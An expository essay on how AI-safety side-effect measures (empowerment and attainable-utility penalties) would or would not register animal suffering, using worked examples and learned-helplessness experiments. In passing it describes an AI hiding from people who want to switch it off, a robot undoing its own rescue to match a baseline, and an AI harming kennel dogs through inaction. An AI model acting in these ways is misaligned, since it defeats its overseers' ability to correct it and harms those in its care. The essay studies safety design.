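# How empowerment and attainable-utility penalties register animal suffering, and what they miss

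## Empowerment, attainable utility and what counts as suffering

Empowerment and attainable utility both measure what an agent can still do, where an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a person or a bat. Empowerment comes from information theory and measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. Attainable utility comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by collecting reward, and measures how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current situation. AI safety researchers have proposed both as safeguards for systems whose designers cannot list in advance everything the system should leave alone. A system that does not know what others want can at least avoid taking away their ability to get it. This reasoning extends to animals, which have goals but cannot tell us what they are. But neither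 measure includes a term for how an animal feels, so each can register suffering only when it accompanies a change in what an agent can do.

An AI system is planning a road along the edge of a wood where a bat hunts, and its designers have told it to protect the bat's options. Felling the old trees would remove places where the bat can roost. Traffic noise may cover the rustle of beetles in the leaf litter, which some bats rely on to find food, so more of the bat's dives fail. Headlights and vibration may frighten the bat night after night while it goes on roosting, hunting and breeding as before. A system that counts what the bat can do would detect the lost roosts, and it would detect the missed beetles if its model of the bat includes hearing, but it might not detect the fright at all.

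### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a motive for robots and simulated creatures that have no particular task. The survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), *Empowerment*, treats the agent's body and world as a noisy channel. Actions go in at one end, and the agent's own sensor readings come out at the other, n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions could carry to the readings:

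E(s) = max I(actions over the next n steps; sensor state after them), starting from state s

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the later reading before anyone knows which actions the agent chose, minus the uncertainty that remains once they know. It is zero if the actions have no bearing on the reading. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, including ways it would never use, so a bat asleep under a roof beam can have high empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than actual reward.

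In a deterministic world, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states that the agent can reach and tell apart. An animal with eight reachable dens has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If building work closes four of them, it has 2 bits. Because of the logarithm, losing a den lowers empowerment more when fewer remain. Going from eight dens to seven lowers it by 0.19 bits, while going from two to one lowers it by a whole bit. The quality of the dens makes no difference, so a flooded den counts as much as a dry one, as long as the animal can reach both and tell which one it is in.

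In the maze that served as the first example of empowerment, the agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. Its empowerment depends on how many squares it can reach, not on how many sequences of actions it can take. Over five steps there are 3,125 possible sequences, but on an open floor they end on only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. The figure is lower near a wall or in a dead end, because more sequences end on the same square.

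Randomness in the outcomes of an animal's actions lowers its empowerment even when it can still reach every outcome. Suppose an animal can head for either of two dens, and one time in ten it ends up in the wrong one. The channel from its choice to where it ends up then carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it ends up in the wrong den half the time, the channel carries nothing, although the animal still visits both dens. Road noise could lower a bat's empowerment in the same way. The bat can still fly everywhere in the wood that it did before, but its choices have less influence on what it finds there.

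The result depends heavily on how the person doing the calculation defines an action, what they have the sensor read and how far ahead they look. Five steps barely take the bat off its branch if each action is a wingbeat, but they cover the wood if each is a flight to another tree. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the sensor an explicit part of the formula, where it selects the components of the future state that count. A sensor that reads only the bat's position would miss any harm to its hearing. If the sensor also read pain, the capacity would measure how well the bat can vary its pain, not how much pain it has.

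Most early empowerment calculations fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, let each action depend on what has happened so far. This suits a hunting animal better, since a bat corrects its course as it closes in. Their version still contains no goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes the practical consequence for people, which is that a loss measured in bits of empowerment doesn't show what a person can still attain by their own standards.

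### Attainable utility and the penalty

Attainable utility adds goals, in the form of reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent might be in, or to each action it might take there. The attainable utility for a reward function is the highest total reward the agent could expect from its present state if it acted perfectly from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about a third of its full value, and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is ten steps.

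*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases a penalty on this quantity. The paper starts from the observation that designers often give an AI the wrong reward function and correct it later, by which time the AI may have broken something needed to satisfy the corrected one. Nobody knows the corrected function beforehand, so the penalty is calculated using stand-ins called auxiliary reward functions, none of which has to be anyone's real goal.

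The calculation uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total if the agent takes that action now and then does as well as it can for ever after. For each auxiliary reward function i, the AI compares the Q-value of the action it is considering with the Q-value of doing nothing for one step (the "no-op"):

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The AI then maximises its task reward less a scaled share of that sum:

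R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here λ sets how cautious the AI should be. In the usual version, Scale is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. Dividing by it makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

In a simple example, the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the AI spends in a storeroom, the AI starts just outside the door, and γ is 0.9. If the AI waits one step and then goes in, it can collect a discounted total of 9. If it goes in at once, it can collect 10. If it permanently locks the door from outside, it can collect nothing. Compared with waiting, going in therefore carries a penalty of 1 and locking the door a penalty of 9. Dividing by the scale, which is 9, and multiplying by the λ of 0.67 that Turner and his co-authors used by default gives final penalties of 0.07 and 0.67. The penalty is much larger for actions the AI cannot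 undo than for those it can easily undo.

In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, the choice of auxiliary functions did not matter much. Random functions worked, and as few as five were enough. They suggest this is because the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others, since a broken machine or a blocked corridor interferes with many goals at once. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested the penalty with a single auxiliary function in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which a clumsy player destroys patterns of living cells. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the AI caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary learner and earned slightly more reward. On another task it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

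Two features of the penalty matter for animals. It compares each action with inaction at that same moment, so the AI has no reason to stop changes that were going to happen anyway. It also applies to both gains and losses in attainable utility, because an AI that hides from people who want to switch it off increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Whose options

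All of this concerns the AI's own prospects. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, a person paces across the AI's path and disappears if the AI bumps into them. The penalty discourages the collision, but only because the AI could then no longer reach any state in which the person is present, and the random reward functions assign high reward to some of those states. It would protect a crate for the same reason. The 2020 paper states that the method neither assumes nor models another agent. A bat beside the road would likewise be treated as part of the environment, and its disappearance would matter to the extent that it changed what the AI could later attain.

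Empowerment can also be measured for the AI itself. Amodei and colleagues suggested limiting side effects by keeping the AI's empowerment low, reasoning that an agent with less control does less damage. Turner and colleagues rejected the idea because the measure depends too much on how one encodes the actions, as in the wingbeat problem.

The alternative is to measure what somebody else can do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed that a robot should act to maintain its human partner's empowerment, computed from how the human's possible movements affect what the human senses. In the paper's simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block it without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and falls when the robot crowds the person. A robot that acts to increase this empowerment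 therefore blocks the beam and otherwise keeps its distance, without needing a definition of "harm".

The robot has to distinguish the person from the surroundings, and it needs a model of what they can do, what they can perceive and how the world responds. Salge and Polani call this a non-trivial problem. They expect the method to work best for obstruction with immediate consequences, since slower effects would require a much longer horizon. Both difficulties are greater with a bat. An engineer can use their own senses to guess what a person perceives, but not what a bat hears.

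Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did for reward what Salge and Polani had done for empowerment. They depart expressly from the side-effect work in which an AI considers only its own future abilities. In their basic setting the AI finishes its task first and the others then have to live with the result, which is roughly the position of a bat after the builders have left. While it works, the AI receives its own reward r₁ multiplied by a coefficient α₁. On the step that brings it to a final state s′, it receives in addition

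γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function that gives the total reward some other agent could expect from s′ onwards. P(V) is the probability that the AI attaches to that function, so the AI need not know which other agents exist or what they want. The "caring coefficients" make the AI more or less selfish by setting how much weight it gives to the reward from its own task (α₁) and to everyone else (α₂). If either coefficient is zero, the AI ignores what that coefficient weights.

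A planner could include several guesses about the bat in this sum, such as that it lives on beetles or that it depends on old trees, and weight each by how likely it seems. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that uses only the worst-off value function among those with nonzero probability. Another of their versions replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value at the start, so the AI loses by leaving others worse off but gains nothing by making them better off.

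That last version differs from Turner and his co-authors' penalty, and anyone designing an animal-centred penalty would have to choose between them. If the designer kept their formula but replaced the AI's attainable utilities with the bat's, the absolute value would penalize the AI as much for freeing a bat from a net as for trapping it there. Penalizing gains makes sense when the worry is an AI that gathers power for itself. That worry doesn't apply to a bat, so a penalty on losses alone seems the better starting point for protecting animals, though it would not on its own give the AI a reason to help.

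*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids the problem of unknown rewards by having the AI project its own kinds of reward onto the agents it meets. This may work for another robot of the same build, but for animals it assumes what is in doubt, that what is good for the AI is good for them.

The newest proposals are based on goals that others might have. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) estimate, for each of a large set of possible goals, the discounted probability that a person would reach it if they tried, then combine these probabilities into one figure in bits. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits, like the animal with eight dens. The estimates rest on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, whereas the usual empowerment formula assumes that the user makes perfect use of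 every option. The theory measures only human power, and Heitzig and Potham expect large applications to raise the question of who counts as human.

No published system appears to compute either measure for a real animal. The founders of empowerment had organisms in mind from the start, but they offered the sugar around a bacterium and social rank among chimpanzees only as illustrations of what it could cover. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) calculates empowerment for the sites of an idealised grid of two-way switches. A site has 1 bit of empowerment when its neighbours lean one way and none when they are evenly split. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on large language models will give something up to avoid killing animals. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The test measures what the agents choose and does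 not estimate what the animals could otherwise have done. Applying empowerment or attainable utility to a bat is therefore an inference from the definitions and from what biologists know about bats, and no one has yet checked it against a working system.

### Suffering, ill health and low fitness

An affective state is a feeling, such as pain, fear, hunger or contentment. Its valence is whether the feeling is good or bad for the animal. Suffering here means an affective state with negative valence, of any severity or duration.

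Only a sentient animal, one able to have experiences, can suffer in this sense. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, note that many thinkers treat sentience as enough to give an animal moral standing in its own right. They cite the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, according to which mammals, birds and octopuses have the neural structures for sentience. They describe insect sentience as still debated, so the case for sentience is much stronger for the bat than for the beetle.

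Suffering is not the same as poor health. A tumour can grow for months before the animal feels anything, and a healthy animal can live in fear of a predator that never attacks. Suffering also differs from low fitness, which in biology means leaving few surviving offspring. A mule is almost always sterile, so its fitness is close to zero, but it may have a pleasant life. A stag can father many calves in a season that it spends half-starved and covered in wounds.

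These distinctions matter because the two measures are much more closely related to health and survival than to feeling. A broken wing limits the places a bat can reach, and death eliminates them all. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. Inferring suffering from such losses requires a further argument.

### Why lost options might indicate suffering

One can assemble such an argument from the reasons that Salge and colleagues give for taking an interest in empowerment at all:

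Premise 1: An animal with more options is better prepared for whatever may happen to it.

Premise 2: An animal that is better prepared has, on average, better prospects of surviving and breeding.

Premise 3: Pain evolved because it signals threats to survival and breeding.

Conclusion: When an animal loses options, it will often be suffering, and when it suffers, it will often have lost options.

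They stated the premises but did not draw this conclusion, because they wanted to motivate robots and explain animal behaviour, and did not claim to measure welfare.

To support the first premise, they ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be ready. As they say, the premise holds when everything else is equal, but in practice everything else often isn't. For example, an extra burrow entrance gives a rabbit another escape route but also lets a stoat in.

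They present the second premise as a hypothesis and say that the work on empowerment does not yet settle it. The clearest support comes from the case of death. A dead animal's actions change nothing, so an animal must stay alive to keep its empowerment above zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) infers from this that more empowerment should mean, on average, a better chance of keeping the body in working order. Among living animals the link is weaker. Senses and brains use energy, and *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) mentions evidence that organisms spend a considerable share of their energy on acquiring and processing information. Fish that live in permanent darkness tend to lose their eyes over the generations. Evolution seems to keep only the options that are worth the energy they use, whereas the empowerment formula counts every outcome that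 an animal can bring about and perceive.

Their example for the third premise is an animal burned by fire. The animal moves away because it feels pain, without having to work out how the burn will affect its chances of survival. The same reasoning extends to fear and hunger. It explains why such feelings exist, but it does not imply that every instance of them accompanies a real threat, just as a smoke alarm can ring when there is no fire.

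Even if all the premises hold on average, the conclusion does not follow, because options and pain would both be only rough indicators of fitness, and two rough indicators of the same thing can be unrelated to each other. Suppose that options and freedom from pain each correlate with fitness at 0.7, which would be a strong relationship by the standards of biology. The correlation between options and freedom from pain could still be zero or very slightly negative. We need evidence about particular harms, such as noise or chronic stress, to tell whether the two are correlated, and for some kinds of suffering they will not be.

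Loss of control links empowerment to suffering more directly, without relying on fitness. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people suffer mental harm when their actions seem to have random outcomes or no effect, a condition that corresponds closely to low empowerment. They also cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, whose participants associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration. Seligman's research on helplessness began with experiments on dogs, so the idea is not limited to people, and a fall in empowerment could itself be part of what makes an animal suffer. But this evidence concerns the misery of having no control and has no bearing on pain that leaves an animal's control intact.

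## What a harm must change before either measure registers it

Pain that leaves an animal's control intact is only one of the harms that empowerment and attainable utility can miss. Both are calculations on a model of the world, and a harm can drop out at several points before it reaches the final figure. For an animal-centred version of either measure to count a harm against an AI's plan, five things have to be true:

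1. The harm alters something besides the animal's feelings: its body, its senses, its chances of survival or its surroundings.
2. The AI's model represents that alteration.
3. The alteration takes effect within the horizon.
4. It changes how much information the animal's actions can carry to its senses (for empowerment) or the best total reward the animal could obtain (for attainable utility).
5. The outcome differs from the baseline, which is usually what would follow if the AI did nothing.

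Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that an agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense and on the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the present state and the action taken. Attainable utility also depends on the transition probabilities, along with a reward function and a discount factor. Under these definitions, a feeling can affect either measure only through one of its inputs.

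A drone that flies low over a field may terrify a sheep for a minute but leave the sheep, the flock and the pasture exactly as they were, so neither measure registers the harm. A gardening robot may spread pellets that kill the snails a thrush eats. This changes the thrush's surroundings, but if the robot's model includes the thrush and not the snails, the thrush's calculated prospects stay the same. A swan that swallows lead fishing weights may take weeks to weaken. If the planner works in one-hour steps with γ = 0.99, its effective horizon is about four days, and a loss three weeks away gets 0.6% of its full weight. An empowerment calculation that stops after 100 hours would omit the loss.

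The fourth condition can fail even when the model is good and the harm is immediate. Suppose an otter fishes in two pools, and dredging fills both with silt that stings its eyes. It can still reach either pool and tell which one it is in, so it keeps its 1 bit of empowerment. If it catches as many fish as before, its attainable utility for catching fish also stays the same. A reward function that scored stinging eyes would register the harm, but somebody would have to think of including it. Random reward functions would register the silt no differently from a harmless change in the colour of the water. The two measures can also disagree. If the dredger fills in one of two equally good pools, the otter's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, but the number of fish it could catch may not change.

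### Neglect and the baseline

The last condition fails when an AI causes harm by doing nothing. Suppose an AI runs a boarding kennel overnight with the task of keeping the electricity bill down, and also controls the valve that fills the water bowls. Leaving the valve shut is inaction, so the penalty is |Q(s, no-op) − Q(s, no-op)|, which is zero. It stays zero at every step until the dogs die of thirst. This gap is most serious for animals in human care, because they depend on somebody acting, while wild animals can often find water elsewhere.

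Turner and colleagues chose this baseline after considering two others. The first compares the present with the world as the AI found it. That would register the empty bowls, but it would also penalize the AI for the movement of a clock's hands and, in a kennel, for nightfall and the dogs growing older. The second compares the present with a world in which the AI had never acted. The dogs go thirsty in that world too, so the AI still receives no penalty for neglecting them. This baseline can also give an AI a reason to undo its own good work. In their example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal, then disposes of it anyway to bring the world back into line with the baseline. A robot rewarded for pulling lambs out of a flooded field would have the same reason to put them back.

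For captive animals, a better baseline might be ordinary care. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure what a bystander loses to an AI assistant by comparing that assistant with a reference one, such as an assistant that acts at random. A designer could make the reference a competent keeper, and a dry water bowl would then count as a loss. But the designer would have to decide what a competent keeper provides, and the no-op baseline is attractive because it spares designers such judgements. It isn't obvious that any such standard exists for a wild deer starving in late winter.

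### Escapable shock, yoked shock and no shock

We can check the fourth condition against experiments from the 1960s and 1970s that varied an animal's control over a harm while keeping the harm itself the same. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier strapped dogs into a cloth hammock and gave them 64 electric shocks through the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For another eight, the panel did nothing, and the shocks were "yoked", each lasting as long as the first group's average for that trial. These dogs typically stopped pressing the panel after about 30 shocks. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage.

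A day later, each dog went into a box divided into two compartments by a shoulder-high barrier. The dogs that had not been in the hammock started at this stage. On each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped the barrier or a minute had passed since the dimming. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks did about as well as the dogs that had received none. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. Seligman and Maier retested those six a week later, and five of them failed every time.

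*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969, two thirds failed to learn to escape and the rest escaped normally. Loss of control also affected rats' physical health. *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease* (Weiss, 1972) reports that psychological factors were the main cause of the stomach ulcers in Weiss's experiments. Macmillan's *Health consequences of a loss of control*, a textbook illustration adapted from Weiss's later work, shows three rats in matching boxes. Two received the same shocks to the tail, and the third received none. The rat that could switch off the shocks by turning a wheel was no more likely to develop ulcers than the unshocked rat, but the rat that had no control over them was more likely to.

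In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman define control in a way that corresponds closely to empowerment. An animal controls an outcome if some response changes how likely the outcome is. If no response does, the outcome is uncontrollable, and the channel from response to outcome carries zero bits. Empowerment also measures how much control the animal has. In one of their examples, an animal receives a reward half of the times that it responds and a fifth of the times that it doesn't. The animal has control by their definition, but the channel carries only 0.07 bits.

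If we count bits for the shock alone, the action is pressing or not pressing the panel, and the sensor reads whether the shock is still on a moment later. A dog that can end the shock has 1 bit. A dog with yoked shocks has 0, because nothing it does affects the reading. A dog with no shocks also has 0, because the reading is always "off". The table lists these figures beside Seligman and Maier's results from the box.

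| Treatment in the first stage | Control over the shock | Average failures to escape later, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | 1 bit | 2.63 |
| Yoked shock | 0 bits | 7.25 |
| No shock | 0 bits | 2.25 |

Empowerment rightly ranks escapable shock above yoked shock, but it wrongly ranks escapable shock above no shock at all. An animal that can end each shock still feels it first, and control does not prevent all of the later effects. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) lists several that control does not change in rats. Rats that can end the shocks show the same stress-hormone response as rats that cannot. They also lose as much of their preference for sugar water, which researchers often treat as a sign of reduced pleasure, and their wheel running drops as much.

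A penalty based on changes in the bit count would repeat this error. Suppose an AI can switch on either kind of shock. The rat has 0 bits if the AI does nothing and 0 bits under yoked shock, so yoked shock incurs no penalty. Escapable shock gives the rat 1 bit, so a penalty on absolute change would apply to the milder treatment but not to the worse one. A penalty on losses alone would apply to neither.

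Even the correct part of the ranking depends on the sensor reading only the shock. If it also reads the wheel's movement, all three rats have 1 bit, because each can sense whether it has turned the wheel. The rat that can end the shock gains nothing more, since the shock's end carries the same information as the wheel's movement. Giving the model fuller senses would therefore remove the one difference that the narrow calculation gets right, even though it seems safer.

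Attainable utility does better if one of the reward functions gives a point for every second without shock. The unshocked animal can then obtain the most reward, the animal with control less, and the yoked animal the least. But someone has to know beforehand that shock matters, and the measure gives little indication of how much worse the yoked animal's position is. In the 1967 experiment, the yoked dogs received 226 seconds of shock in total, the same as the average for the dogs with control, yet the two groups behaved very differently the next day.

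Seligman and Maier originally thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and that this knowledge undermined their efforts to escape. Baratta and colleagues recall that they first expected uncontrollable food to have a similar effect on animals that later had to work for food. On that view, having zero bits of control would be harmful in itself. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed the explanation. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that what an animal can learn is that it has control.

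The evidence for the revision comes mostly from rats. Inescapable shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and these cells increase fear and inhibit escape. When a rat can end the shock, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this and dampen the brainstem response. Activating the serotonin cells with drugs produces the same passive, fearful behaviour without any shock. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, questions whether this evidence is enough to discard the original theory.

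If the revision is right, the shock causes the harm and control protects against it. That would explain why having 0 bits of control over the shock didn't harm the dogs that were never shocked. Low empowerment would then be a warning sign only where there is something bad to control, and the formula has no term for whether anything bad is present.

### Where the animal ends and its surroundings begin

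The helpless dogs were physically able to jump the barrier. Some crossed it between trials, and dogs that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump across to get out when the experimenters opened a door on the far side at the end of a session. The empowerment formula takes the maximum over everything an animal could do, so a helpless dog facing the barrier has the same 1 bit of control over the shock as a normal dog. The calculation would therefore miss the most visible result of the experiment, which is that the helpless dogs sat through shocks they could have escaped.

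Fear raises the same difficulty outside the laboratory. Suppose a deer can spend the evening in a wood, a thicket, a stream bed or a meadow, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If fear keeps it out of the meadow, three places remain, and log₂ 3 is 1.58 bits. Whether the deer has lost 0.42 bits depends on where one draws the line between the deer and its surroundings. If fear belongs to the part of the deer that chooses, the loss is zero, because the formula counts choices the deer would never make. If fear belongs to the deer's body, as a lame leg does, it prevents the deer from carrying out a choice to enter the meadow, and the loss is 0.42 bits.

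Fear could arguably be treated as part of the body, since Salge and colleagues place the body in the channel, outside the agent that chooses, and the brain is part of the body. But the deer's hunger, habits and curiosity arise in the same brain as its fear. If all of these are placed outside the agent, nothing is left to choose, and the deer has zero empowerment whatever happens to it. The definition of empowerment doesn't fix the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, so whoever builds the model has to decide where it lies.

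A field experiment in Mozambique shows that fear alone can keep animals out of a habitat. After leopards and wild dogs disappeared from Gorongosa National Park, bushbuck, which are forest antelopes, spread onto the treeless floodplains. Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading impacts of large-carnivore extirpation in an African ecosystem*, simulated predators there, and the bushbuck moved back within 48 hours. The simulated predators could not kill anything, so the bushbuck could still use the open ground as easily as before. An empowerment calculation based on the true transition probabilities would therefore give the same figure before and after the experiment. With real leopards it would probably show a loss, because some of the bushbuck that ventured out would die. But the experiment did not establish how the bushbuck felt, and an animal that avoids danger by staying under cover may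 be calm there.

A measure can register such avoidance if it is calculated from what an animal actually does. Yang and colleagues use "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later states, calculated for the agent's actual behavior rather than maximized over possible behaviors. They tested it in simulated grids where an AI assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander goes about their own business. The assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, often because moving a box out of the user's path put it in the bystander's.

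The deer's effective empowerment falls when fear keeps it out of the meadow. If the deer used all four places equally and now uses the other three equally, the figure falls from 2 bits to 1.58. But it also falls when the deer has no reason to go anywhere. A well-fed deer that spends nine evenings out of ten in the thicket, and divides the rest equally among the other three places, has 0.63 bits. By this measure the contented deer is much worse off than the frightened one, and an AI that tried to keep the figure high would have a reason to disturb resting animals. Averaging over a season would help with short rests, but not with animals that live quietly most of the time.

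The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose avoids this problem, because it depends on what an individual would do if it had each of many possible goals. If C(g) is the discounted probability of reaching goal g, then with the setting they recommend

power = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over all the possible goals

Squaring the probabilities gives extra weight to reliability. Two goals that someone is sure to reach contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals that they each have a 50% chance of reaching contribute 1.

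If we treat the four places as the deer's possible goals and ignore discounting, a calm deer that would reach any of them has 2 bits of power. If a frightened deer that wanted the meadow grass would enter the meadow only one time in ten, the sum is 3.01 and its power is 1.59 bits. The deer resting in the thicket still has 2 bits, because the calculation depends on where it would go if it wanted to. The same approach registers the helplessness of Seligman and Maier's dogs. With escaping the shock as the goal, the dogs with no earlier shocks succeeded on 78% of trials and the yoked dogs on 28%.

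The result depends on the model of behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses an earlier version that combines habit with imperfect planning, and a planner might treat a deer's avoidance of open ground as a habit. But no one can ask a deer what it would do if it wanted something else. Biologists could put better food in the meadow and see whether the deer comes, but that would cover only one goal. Even with a complete model, the measure would count only whether the animal reaches its goals, so a starving deer that crosses the meadow in terror would score the same as one that crosses calmly.

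### Penalties for relief, and comparisons between species

A penalty on absolute change applies to relief as well as harm, and the usual scaling can make the penalty for relief larger. Suppose a calf is grazing beside a ditch, and the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step on which the calf can graze. With γ = 0.9, a free calf can obtain a discounted total of 10. A calf in the ditch has a small chance of climbing out, so say it can obtain 1. Pushing the calf in and pulling it out both change the total by 9. But Turner and colleagues' formula divides that change by the value of doing nothing, which is 10 for the free calf and 1 for the trapped calf. Before multiplication by λ, the penalty is therefore 0.9 for pushing the calf in and 9 for pulling it out. The worse off the animal already is, the larger the penalty for helping it. Including other reward functions would dilute this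 effect, and dividing by a fixed number would make the two penalties equal, but the AI would still be penalized for the rescue.

A designer could keep the penalty on absolute change in the AI's own attainable utilities but penalise only losses in the animals' attainable utilities. Pulling the calf out would then add nothing to the part of the penalty that concerns the calf.

Some treatments would still be penalized, because the animal must lose options before regaining them. Suppose surgery would cure a lame dog but require two weeks in a crate afterwards. The dog scores half a point for each day of lameness, nothing for each day in the crate and one point for each healthy day. The surgery raises the dog's attainable utility only if γ¹⁴ is greater than 0.5, which requires an effective horizon of about three weeks or more. With a shorter horizon, even a penalty on losses alone would count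 the surgery as a harm.

Empowerment is hard to compare between species because it depends on how actions and sensations are encoded. A real animal can move by any distance, however small. As Jung and colleagues explain, in a continuous world without randomness every action can have its own distinct outcome, so empowerment is always at its maximum. They therefore add a little artificial noise, which in effect limits how finely the agent can act or perceive. The number of bits then depends on how much noise the researcher chooses to add.

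Suppose a snail can reach any point along a metre of wall, and the model distinguishes positions a centimetre apart. The snail has 100 possible outcomes, or 6.6 bits. A bat that can reach any point along a kilometre of hedge also has 6.6 bits if the model distinguishes positions ten metres apart, but 10 bits if it distinguishes positions one metre apart. A planner could try to match the resolution to each animal's senses, but it would still have to choose how long a step lasts and how many steps to look ahead.

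Losses depend less on the model's resolution than totals do. Halving the wall or the hedge removes 1 bit however finely the model divides it. But that doesn't mean the two losses matter equally to the animals. An AI that only added up bits would treat losing half a metre of wall as equal to losing half a kilometre of hedge.

An animal's measured empowerment also depends on which actions the modeller lists. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off. Its empowerment is higher near a waiting passenger because the pick-up action has an effect there. Without that action on the list, the passenger would not affect the taxi's empowerment. Sparrows bathe in dust, and if the modeller leaves this out, paving over a sparrow's patch of dry soil may not lower its measured empowerment. People know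 far more about what dogs do than about what carp or octopuses do, so a penalty based on empowerment would probably protect dogs better.

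## Noise that hides the sounds an animal needs

Empowerment depends on what an animal senses as well as on what it does, and noise can interfere with its senses without changing its body, food or habitat. Some bats hunt beetles by listening for their rustling, which lies mostly between 3 and 30 kHz. Close to a busy road, traffic noise overlaps much of that range.

Noise can spoil a hunt by masking or by distraction. Masking noise hides a sound by overlapping it in frequency and time. Distracting noise lets the sound reach the ear clearly but takes up attention the animal needs to pick it out. Only masking changes the signal at the ear, so whether a model registers distraction depends on where the modeller places the animal's sensor.

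### How masking limits information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality explains why masking cannot raise empowerment. Let A be an animal's action, Y the sound that would reach it in quiet conditions, and Z what it hears once noise has mixed with that sound. If A affects Z only through Y, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; Y)

An animal cannot learn more about the effects of its action from a sound mixed with noise than from the clean sound. This holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for empowerment, which is the maximum of this information over all those ways. The noise must be independent of the animal's actions, however. If drivers brake whenever a deer steps onto the road, the change in traffic noise carries information about the deer's action, and the inequality no longer applies.

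The animal with two dens ends up in the wrong one a tenth of the time, so it has 0.53 bits of empowerment. Suppose it tells the dens apart by the sound of a stream beside one of them, and a generator masks that sound, so the animal misjudges which den it is in a tenth of the time. The two kinds of error combine to a rate of 18%, and its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits, even though the generator has not changed where the animal can go.

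Masking doesn't reduce an animal's empowerment if the hidden sound doesn't depend on the animal's actions. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent next to a box that it cannot push. The agent's empowerment is the same whether or not it can perceive the box. By the same reasoning, an animal's empowerment doesn't fall when it can no longer hear distant thunder, because its actions couldn't have influenced the thunder.

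Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a limit on how much information a sound can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. The formula applies when the noise is random and evenly spread over the band. With a band of 10 kHz and a signal ten times as powerful as the noise, C is about 34,600 bits per second. If the noise becomes as powerful as the signal, C falls to 10,000 bits per second. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calculates empowerment with a channel of this kind and counts the actions of other agents as part of the noise. A model of a bat could count traffic as noise in the same way.

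These figures are upper bounds, which an engineer could approach with an ideal code. A bat extracts far less information from a beetle's footsteps, which are not a code. Locating one beetle among 64 possible places takes 6 bits, and bats in the experiment described below took about five seconds to do it, so they used little more than one bit per second. A fall in the bound from 34,600 to 10,000 bits per second might therefore ruin a hunt or make no difference to it.

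We can use the ratio S/N to work out how noise shortens the distance at which a bat can hear a beetle. The power of a sound from a small source falls with the square of the distance. If the noise becomes ten times as powerful, the bat has to be at about a third of the distance to hear the beetle equally well, and the area within earshot shrinks to a tenth.

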